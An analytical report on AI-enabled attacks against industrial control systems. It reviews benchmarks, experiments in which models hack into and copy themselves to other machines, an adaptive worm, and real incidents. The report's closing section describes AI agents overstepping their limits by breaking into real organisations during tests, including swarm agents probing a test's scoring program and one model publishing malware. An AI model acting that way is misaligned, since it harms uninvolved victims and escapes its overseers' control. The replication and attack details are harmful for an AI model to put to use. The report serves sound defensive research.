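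PLCBench probably overstates how easily an agent could do lasting damage. The processes were simple, and the protective rules ran on the same PLC that the agent was attacking. The test had no operators to notice the rising water and no separate safety system. Keeping the water level above 85% for half a minute, as in the simulation, wouldn't damage a real tank, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim to show equipment damage.

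It may also understate how easily an agent could interrupt a service. The rules barred agents from stopping or reprogramming the controllers, the method the intruder used to shut down a turbine at the smaller Polish heating plant. Stopping a controller takes much less understanding of the process than balancing four tanks.

### Breaking into the controller itself

The agents in PLCBench used connections that the controllers were configured to accept. Sometimes an attacker may need to exploit a flaw in the controller instead, and the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with that. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported the result in September with a warning about PLCs that water utilities use, but the experiment was narrower than the headline suggests.

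Forescout's researchers already had an exploit for one industrial controller (a PLC) and wanted to adapt it to a similar model. They gave Claude the exploit, a copy of the second controller's built-in software, analysis tools and the physical device. Claude soon crashed the controller. Getting it to run code of the attacker's choice took much longer, and the first attempts failed. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, pointed it to the important part of the program, and helped it analyse sections of code when it got stuck.

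Claude eventually produced a working exploit. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. After solving the main problem, Claude needed only 12 minutes to go from a harmless test to two pieces of code that made the PLC send network messages. The researchers then asked it to plan software for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of its experiments destroyed the device.

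Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. The test is therefore poor evidence that a novice could now attack such a controller. It is also poor evidence of what the best models could do by September, because it used Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had already far outperformed at writing exploits.

An attacker who can run code on a PLC may be able to bypass protective rules that limit damage. In earlier work, Forescout's researchers used the original exploit in a scenario where they overrode the safety system of a movable bridge. That took a great deal of human expertise, and the Claude experiment didn't attempt anything similar. The destroyed controller is a serious failure for an attacker trying to take over equipment quietly, but it might be enough for one who only wants to cause an outage.

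### What the testers supplied

In every test, people handed the model something that a real attacker would have to obtain.

| Test | What the testers supplied | What a real attacker would still need | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about the target | Access to the target, and a way to carry out the plan | Workable plans in about 90% of attempts, by three models |
| CritBench | A connection to the device, and protocol tools in some runs | A route to the substation's network, and an effect on real power equipment | 98.1% of live tasks, by GPT-5.1 with tools |
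| Cooling Tower | A position inside an undefended network | A way in from outside, and a way past defenders | 3 of 10 runs, by Mythos Preview |
| PLCBench | Access to a PLC, a description of the process, and live readings | A route to the control network, and a way past operators and separate safety systems | 38 of 48 attempts, by GPT-5.5 |
| Forescout | An existing exploit, the controller's software, a device to practise on, and expert help | All of these, a route to the device, and a physical effect | Code running on one controller |

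How much the supplied access matters depends on the target. A PLC exposed to the internet with no password gives an attacker roughly the access the PLCBench agents had, but not the description of the process. At a utility with well-separated networks, reaching the PLC could be the hardest part of the attack.

### Is knowledge of the plant still a barrier?

Many industrial-security specialists think attackers mainly lack an understanding of the industrial processes they target. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues this using a review by Kaspersky, a security company, of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Kaspersky's researchers called many recent attempts to tamper with industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

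Help Net Security compares two cases from Israel and attributes their different outcomes entirely to knowledge of the industrial process. At a food producer, an intruder held refrigeration valves open until liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. In the other case, malware aimed at water and desalination plants deleted itself because of an error in its code. Its developers had apparently wanted it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but hadn't written a working function to do so.

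That seems too strong. The water malware failed partly because of ordinary programming mistakes, which current models are good at fixing. The refrigeration attack required knowing that liquid would ruin a compressor, but this is standard refrigeration engineering that a language model has probably read about many times.

CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks AI is removing the protection that industrial systems got from obscurity. Only a few experts understood these systems, he argues, but attackers can now get that knowledge on demand by having an AI agent learn the system for them. He expects groups a level below the most capable states to gain abilities that only those states used to have.

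The tests support him on general expertise. Models in CritBench could read substation files, and three of the models Frenos tested could usually produce a workable plan. In the Monterrey intrusion, a commercial model recognised the water utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target but failed to get through it. Help Net Security sees that recognition as a sign that the knowledge gap is closing. But it takes much less expertise to know what a gateway is for than to know how to damage the plant behind it.

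An agent also needs local knowledge that no textbook contains, such as which number at a particular pumping station is the set point, or what happens when the tank reaches 90%. PLCBench is the best evidence that an agent can work out such things by experiment. Zhou and colleagues conclude that defenders should treat undocumented variables and scarce knowledge of the target as "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries". Their results support this conclusion for small processes with good feedback.

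Experimenting on a live plant is riskier for the attacker. Each trial may move real water, and an operator may notice. The agent also can't reset the plant after a mistake, the way the testers could reset PLCBench. Sabin notes that industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack could disrupt them. A wrong guess can also ruin a controller, as it did Forescout's. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore cause an outage before it understands the plant well enough to control it.

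A patient attacker could study a system more quietly by only reading data. Thomas told Sabin that AI could map an industrial network without the time pressure that human hackers face. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 spent months on this kind of study, and an agent that could do it in days would save much of that effort. The agent would still have to avoid detection, and in its tests, Irregular found GPT-6 Astra little better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol.

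The need to understand a plant's process therefore protects it less than it used to, especially against an attacker who only wants to stop a service. That knowledge probably still matters a good deal for causing precise or lasting damage at a large plant, which may have thousands of variables, while the hardest process in PLCBench had four tanks. A better test would put an agent on an unfamiliar simulated plant, with trained operators monitoring the process and a safety system the agent couldn't reach through the same controller.

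## Testing whether AI can run and spread on the devices it enters

An intruder can stop a pump and leave, but keeping control requires a lasting foothold. An attacker rarely needs a language model running on a camera or an industrial controller to maintain one. That is the hardest kind of foothold to achieve, although people often picture it when they argue about whether AI could keep control of devices.

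### Three ways to inhabit a machine

In the simplest version, the device holds only a small conventional program that receives instructions from a language model running elsewhere. Mirai's hijacked cameras received commands from a server in the same way. Almost any device can hold such a program, but if the operator cuts the connection or the company hosting the model closes the account, the program can only carry out the instructions it already has.

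*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a variant of this in which an agent spreads without copying any model weights. Some agents consist of a few text files and a freely available program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent can spread by copying its text files to another computer. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and predicts that these agents would be about as hard to shut down.

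A small model could also run on the device itself. It would keep working without a connection, but the device would need enough memory to hold the model and a processor fast enough to run it at a useful speed.

The most demanding way for an AI to spread is to install a full copy of a capable model on a server it has taken over. The server needs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large models at a practical speed. The installed copy doesn't depend on any company and can direct simple programs on smaller devices.

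| Form | What runs on the captured machine | What it depends on | What sceptics doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered malware | A small conventional program | A connection to a model elsewhere | Very little, since Mirai did this without AI |
| Small model on the device | The model and the software that runs it | Enough memory and speed | Whether a model that fits is good enough to hack anything |
| Full copy on a server | A capable model, able to direct other devices | A server with suitable GPUs | Whether attackers can find enough such servers, and whether the largest models can spread at all |

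### Memory and copying time

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB) when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 13.5 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The device also needs memory for its operating system and for the text the model is working on.

Few connected devices come close. The off-brand TV boxes that Anthropic bought for an experiment had 1 to 4 GB of memory, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The other figures below for small devices are rough because products vary widely.

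| Device | Typical memory | Could it hold the 13.5 GB model? |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Under 1 MB to a few hundred MB | No |
| Camera | 64 to 512 MB | No |
| Home router | 128 MB to 1 GB | No |
| Off-brand TV box | 1 to 4 GB | Only by sharing it with other boxes |
| Phone | 6 to 16 GB | Barely, on the largest |
| Data-centre server | 80 GB on a common type of GPU, often with several GPUs | Yes, even at 54 GB |

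A camera with 256 MB of memory would need more than 50 times as much to run the AI, so the sceptics are right about today's cameras and PLCs.

Smaller models fit on some cheap hardware. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768 MB model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but interpreted "about a third" as 33 and switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list. One evening's experiment is only an anecdote, but a model that can't keep to a list of three devices would probably struggle to map a utility's control network.

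Copying time is less of an obstacle than memory. At 100 megabits a second, copying 54 GB takes 72 minutes and copying 13.5 GB takes 18. Uploading the larger file over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take six hours. Field equipment may have much slower links. At one megabit a second, sending 54 GB to a remote pumping station would take five days and would probably interfere with its normal traffic.

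### Copying a model from server to server

AISI's RepliBench benchmark measures the skills a model would need to copy itself. Some of its tasks involve buying computing power and passing a provider's identity checks, because a model could rent a machine instead of breaking into one. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

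These scores are for separate, simplified tasks. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would get through all four only about 13% of the time. Models also did better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found no evidence that they tried to replicate unless instructed to.

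In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of the whole sequence, from breaking into a machine to running a copy of a model on it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on one simulated machine and gave it a second machine as a target. The target ran a web application that had one planted flaw and stored a login for the machine. One prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, take the login, and install a working copy of a model along with the software that runs it. The agent received no help after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

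| Model doing the copying | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

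Anthropic keeps the weights of Opus 4.6 on its own systems, so the model's 81% is for copying the weights of the larger Qwen model instead. The result shows that Opus 4.6 was good at breaking in and installing a model, but not that it could escape from Anthropic. The two Qwen models in the table are open-weight and did copy themselves.

The larger Qwen model refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs. Refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model, because whoever deploys it can remove them with further training. The rates that exclude refusals therefore better indicate what a determined attacker could achieve.

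The older Claude models seldom failed at breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. It usually failed to transfer the weights, and the next version often failed to get the copy running. Most of the improvement over those nine months was in ordinary system administration, such as moving large files and installing software. Developers are unlikely to hold that skill back, because many of their customers pay for it.

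Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked new targets, the success rate was 9% for the second machine in the chain and 6% for the third. In a separate demonstration, they rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one prompt on the first server, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself to the other three in turn, using a different flaw each time. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often others would get that far. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed only about 4% of the time.

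### How many hosts a copy must try

The number of AI copies tends to grow if their reproduction number is above one and shrink if it is below. This measure, taken from epidemiology, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy tries *n* suitable hosts, with a chance *p* of success at each, its reproduction number is *n* × *p*.

At a 33% success rate, a copy has to try more than three suitable hosts, on average, to make one new copy. It needs more than five at 19% and about 17 at 6%. At the 81% that Opus 4.6 achieved, it needs fewer than two.

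A reproduction number slightly above one doesn't guarantee growth. Suppose each copy finds exactly four suitable hosts and has a one-in-three chance of spreading to each, for a reproduction number of 1.33. The first copy would fail at all four hosts about 20% of the time, and its line of descendants would eventually die out about 43% of the time. An attacker who started with five copies would reduce the chance that all five lines die out to under 2%.

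These calculations count only suitable hosts. In the Palisade experiment, a host was suitable if the copy could reach it and exploit its flaw, and if it had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. The larger Qwen model's files took up about 119 GB. If one reachable machine in 10,000 met all these conditions, a copy with a 33% success rate would have to search about 30,000 machines to replace itself. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

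Time is less of a constraint. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that survived for a day could make at least 24 attempts.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they exploited stopped them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto, that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it finds.

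The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Guan and colleagues released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Only five of the machines represented servers with GPUs. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent prompts to the model on a GPU server and acted on its output. Running the model only on servers gets around the memory limits of cameras and routers.

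In 15 seven-day runs, the worm on average gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62%. The paper puts the share under full control at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

Attempts to exploit a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but the worm made up for this by having different copies try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 82% of the time. After a week the worm controlled only 70% of the machines, so some evidently remained difficult however often it tried. About two-thirds of the failed exploits came from badly formed code, which a stronger model would be more likely to get right.

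The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Using published information about them, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws from April and May 2026. Defenders therefore can't assume that an older model can exploit only older flaws. This matters for utilities, which patch slowly, although the test used ordinary computers, not industrial controllers.

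The researchers made the worm's task easier by planting at least one flaw on every machine, leaving out antivirus software and active firewalls, and letting every machine communicate with all the others. They also supplied tools that handled most of the installation. With these, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had exploited. During the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, so the worm didn't have to install a model itself. In a separate test, it installed a working model on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

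Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the captured machines wouldn't neutralise the worm, which seems too strong a claim for their design. A copy without a GPU can't run the model, so if a defender disconnected all five GPU servers, the other copies would have no model to query unless they could reach one elsewhere. Defenders would also have had some time to do this, because the worm took about five days to reach half the network. It was far slower than a worm with fixed exploits because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target.

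### Fifteen TV boxes

Household devices might replace the GPU servers if many of them shared one model. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. The model ran but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need 21 minutes to write a 500-token command and about 34 hours to write an attack of 95 such commands, not counting the time to read the results.

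Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, which is much too large to run on a TV box, reached all eight in four of five trials. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that no other open model in the test did this. Zhou and Freeman describe the results as an upper bound on real-world success because they had left a maintenance connection on each device open without a password. Some cheap TV boxes do ship with that connection open, according to Centrum.cz.

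The experiments therefore used different models for different jobs. The models that fit on cheap devices could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The model that completed the whole cycle was too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Small models are already fairly good at adapting to new hardware, whereas a conventional worm needs a programmer to prepare it for each type of device. A model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine hardware types, which included small circuit boards and desktop computers. When each generation passed notes to the next, its setup success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, Centrum.cz reports.

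Even a huge network of TV boxes would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, one for every 15 devices. Together, those copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, which would fill about five ordinary AI servers. However, an attacker would benefit from the fact that nobody could switch off the whole network at once.

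Such slow copies would also be vulnerable to routine clean-up. When internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, the average one lasted about five and a half days. At that rate, a copy spread over 15 boxes with no spares would lose its first box after about nine hours on average, but setting up the larger model took 71 to 150 hours. A replicator that kept spare boxes and moved pieces of the model around could last longer, but it would have to do more work to maintain itself. Smaller models that fit on fewer devices would be less vulnerable.

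Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois noted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody outside Anthropic had verified the work when it appeared, though he called the findings unsurprising and in line with similar research. He thinks people who use AI to improve their own hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems acting alone.

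### How much the laboratory conditions matter

The researchers planted all the flaws in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, and all were of known types. Real attackers exploit the same types, and some real targets are even easier to break into, such as the water utilities with default passwords. But on a real network only a few machines are vulnerable, and an agent has to find them. The Palisade agents didn't have to search, and although the Toronto worm did, every machine it found had a flaw. The success rates are therefore plausible for vulnerable machines but far too high for machines chosen at random.

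The main limit on full copies is the shortage of suitable chips. Most utilities have little reason to keep GPU servers, so a copy would be more likely to find suitable hardware at a university, a cloud company or an AI developer. Air and colleagues reply that capable models are shrinking while GPUs become more common, and that the 27-billion-parameter model is already small enough for high-end consumer hardware. If a gaming computer can run a copy, many more hosts become suitable, and the reproduction number rises even if the model doesn't get better at hacking.

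Neither experiment included defenders. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Copying 119 GB in an hour takes more than 260 megabits a second, which an alert administrator at a small utility would notice. Air and colleagues answer that such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, and that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. But the 10-day figure covers intrusions of every kind, and many are much less conspicuous than a transfer this large.

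The researchers deliberately left out features that would help the Toronto worm hide, so it was easy to recognise from its network traffic. A criminal could add those features, and nobody has published a test of how well they would work. Neither experiment tested whether copies could survive a determined effort by an operator to remove them and regain control. The models AISI tested were weakest at the simplified tasks that came closest to this.

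AI companies guard the weights of their strongest models, and those models need far more hardware than a 27-billion-parameter one. Watkins, one of the experts in the Live Science article, said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. These barriers are a good reason to doubt that the best hacking models will soon spread from server to server, but they give less protection against open-weight models. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent didn't copy the weights from its own machine because it worked out that it could download them from Hugging Face.

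An attacker can also use a closed model without having its weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's concern about agents that steal people's credentials and use them to access commercial AI services. The AI company could stop such an agent by closing the accounts, but it would first have to recognise the activity, and the agent might switch to other stolen accounts.

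Steered malware is therefore the most practical way for an AI to inhabit the water utility's systems. A small program on the gateway could send readings from the control network to a model running anywhere and carry out the model's instructions, while the PLC kept running its usual program. The operator's best defence is to control the connection. A one-way gateway would stop new instructions from reaching the control network over that route, although a program already inside could still act on the instructions it had.

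## Reading the record of real incidents

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the target and decided how much help the AI received. A real victim's network isn't set up to suit the attacker, so a real break-in can be better evidence than a laboratory success. But the records of real break-ins are less complete, because attackers destroy evidence and victims keep quiet. The companies that publish the details also often sell security products or AI models.

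A headline about AI attacking a water utility could describe a criminal who had a chatbot write a script, or an agent that picked the utility, broke in and stopped its pumps. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Who chose the target?
- Which parts of the attack did the AI carry out?
- What defences did it get past?
- Did any physical equipment stop or change its behaviour?
- Who is reporting the attack, and what do they sell?

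An attack can look impressive in one respect and ordinary in another. For example, an agent that works alone for four days but only gets past default passwords has shown independence and speed, but little hacking skill.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts. The recovered files are unusually good evidence because investigators normally see only the traces an attack leaves on the victim's machines.

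The attacker got into the utility's office network in January, and used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords, searching databases and moving between machines. When part of it failed, Claude rewrote that part. A second program, for controlling captured computers, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. All the techniques were publicly known. Dragos was more struck by the speed, since Claude did in hours what would usually take days or weeks.

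The attacker then told Claude to explore the internal network. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which draws on Dragos's full report, nobody asked it to look for industrial systems. Claude found the gateway between the office and industrial systems, worked out its purpose, and recommended it as a priority target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords, and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had entered the control network or seen its readings.

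Claude chose the gateway as a target after a person had chosen the utility. This matters to utilities because an intruder looking for customer records may now learn within hours that industrial equipment is nearby. The attempt on the gateway was technically simple. Claude guessed passwords from a list, as the Mirai malware did in 2016, and failed because the correct password wasn't on it.

However, that failure is weak evidence about current models. The attack took place a month before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1, which was already old. A model from late 2026 might search the gateway's software for a flaw instead of guessing.

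Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes that AI acting autonomously to compromise and disrupt infrastructure does not appear in real attacks on industrial systems, and that current models add no new industrial techniques. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it profits from fear of such attacks and has little reason to play them down. Its conclusion therefore deserves more weight than the paper's download page, which advertises the first documented AI-assisted attack on an operational technology (OT) environment, although the attempt got no further than a login page. The analysis dates from the spring of 2026, though, and several later cases are relevant to its conclusion.

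### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese group had used its AI for espionage. People selected the targets and the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). TheBlaze's *Unprecedented* reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, banks, technology companies and government agencies, and didn't succeed against all of them.

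The percentage describes how people and AI divided the work, not how difficult the work was. If it roughly matches the share of working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, which would be a serious change even if the AI had no more skill than they did. The time saved was probably smaller, because the AI sometimes presented publicly available information as a discovery and the attackers had to check its claims.

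Anthropic could see how the attackers used its service, so its account is better informed than most. But outsiders can't check the percentage, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that Claude is capable and that the company catches misuse.

### Seven energy companies

AI agents did more of the work in an attack on an Asian government in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the attackers' files in an online archive and published its research on 12 August. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, which cites Dream's report, describes 12 waves of attack over four days, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and copied at least 2,564 personnel records.

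The agents also established lasting access to some government information systems. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found AI-assisted persistence only in research, so if Dream is right, attackers have since begun to use it. Nobody has reported how long the access survived once the victim started looking for it.

Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI...* (2026) reports that the attackers built their system from two freely available agent programs, neither designed for hacking. Dream couldn't identify the underlying model, but the attackers got round its safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. When one technique failed, the system assigned another agent to find an alternative online. Dream didn't name the victim, but a source told the *Financial Times* that it was Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August, according to the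 security company Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

The defences were poor. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, another security company, as saying that the agents "invented nothing new". The agents found passwords based on employee numbers, for example, and a service that didn't check whether login tokens were genuine. The case is strong evidence that agents can run a long intrusion and change course by themselves, but not that they could do so against a well-protected network.

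The most alarming claim for infrastructure is that the attack reached at least seven energy companies. The accounts differ on what "reached" means. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) and the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS describe something more serious than the newsletter does.

| Account | What happened to the energy companies |
|---|---|
| Exploring ChatGPT | The system extended its reconnaissance towards more than seven |
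| Tom's Hardware | The attackers expanded their activity to at least seven |
| Lagonsin | The operation moved into at least seven |
| TechRadar | The attack went on to hit at least seven |
| CBINEWS | The attackers broke into at least seven |

Reconnaissance can mean only scanning a company's public servers. The account with the most direct citation makes the weakest claim, and none of the five accounts describes theft from a particular energy company or access to control equipment. Until Dream or a victim gives more detail, the safest reading is that agents scouted the energy companies and may have entered some of their systems. TechRadar also reports that the attack used eight AI models, apparently mistaking the eight agents for separate models.

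### Swiss infrastructure operators

The clearest confirmation that AI agents have broken into infrastructure operators comes from Switzerland. On 24 November 2026, the country's National Cyber Security Centre published *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice about its first reported attacks of this kind. The attackers used ready-made agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. Security teams use the same software to test their own defences.

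The notice said that every known attack had compromised the victim's IT systems. But two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, counted five attacks, four of them successful (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). Three of the five had targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those had succeeded. There were no major outages, and Antipov adds that there was no information about any compromise of industrial control systems.

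Four out of five is almost certainly not the true success rate. A company that suffers a break-in investigates it and may find the agent's traces, but if its firewall blocks the agent, it has little reason to notice, let alone tell the government. The real number of attempts could be far higher.

The agency hasn't named the victims of the Swiss attacks, so it is unclear which services were involved or whether agents got into a power or water company. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* lists providers of electricity, water and telecommunications among the targets. Constantin, using the same broadcaster's reporting, gives that list only as the Swiss definition of critical infrastructure.

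These attacks required little from the attackers. The Swiss agency says such agents use default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities, and that the number of agents available online has almost doubled since October. According to *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), Italy's incident-response team also reported agents entering large numbers of systems within hours, and the European Commission confirmed a breach of its personnel, medical and translation systems. An FBI notice quoted in Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* lists energy and telecommunications among the sectors that attackers have targeted with one of these tools since at least August.

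The same article, from a partisan American outlet, quotes a Google report that Russian hackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". That would be more advanced than trying known passwords, but it covers only one part of an attack, and a person may still have chosen whom to attack and what to do afterwards. Models have sometimes chosen targets themselves. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by security researchers at Unit 42, in which a model failed to exploit one vulnerability, rated the target as low-value and searched for a better one without a person telling it to switch.

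Dragos's conclusion from the spring therefore needs to be split into two parts. AI agents have now compromised the office systems of infrastructure operators, though it is unknown how much humans directed them. There is still no recorded case of agents disrupting the services themselves.

### Attacks with no sign of AI

Some of the most disruptive attacks of 2026 apparently did not involve AI. In July, attackers hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with indications of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI generated malware*. CBINEWS reported on 17 August that there was no evidence of AI use in the recent attacks on American water systems. Most of the systems hit were small and had exposed programmable logic controllers.

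The US warning about an AI-generated script came a few days later. Sabin notes that the script's target, a type of PLC, had played a key role in the water attacks, which makes the earlier all-clear less certain. But George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity in the warning as mainly reconnaissance, tool development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Attackers evidently have AI-written tools for equipment that water utilities use, though none of these accounts links such a tool to a particular town's loss of water pressure.

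Attackers spoiled tons of food that autumn by warming up supermarket freezers across Europe, Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* reports. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the attacks were not AI-enabled, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Hackers are raising the temperatures in supermarket freezers*.

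It is harder to prove that an attack didn't involve AI than to prove that it did. Investigators could describe the AI's role in Monterrey and Taiwan because they found the attackers' files, and Anthropic could do so because the spies used its service. An AI-written script looks much like any other script once it reaches a PLC. Attackers can also run a model on their own computers, where no company can read their requests. Il Foglio reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky does this, and that researchers found traces of a programming agent in documents the group had used to hide malware. AI may therefore have contributed to attacks that nobody has linked to it.

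Broader counts of attacks don't show an obvious surge either. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a *Financial Times* analysis. If the 2026 pace held, the year's total would be about 10,000, an increase of 41%, compared with an average of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. The company's head of security research, Charl van der Walt, said that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Extortion is only one kind of attack, but it is common, and criminals would have good reason to automate it.

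### Attacks that nobody ordered

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without any person telling them to. These incidents are useful evidence of the agents' abilities because nobody had planted a flaw in the victims' systems or prepared a way in.

The largest attack was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* notes that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated the attack independently of OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

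The agents got into a working technology company that had not agreed to take part. But the operation involved hundreds of agents running a leading developer's models, so it is weak evidence about what a single agent or a criminal with a modest budget could do. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended and four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that researchers had connected the agents to further attacks.

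Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Because the models got into live systems several times, a lucky accident is a less likely explanation.

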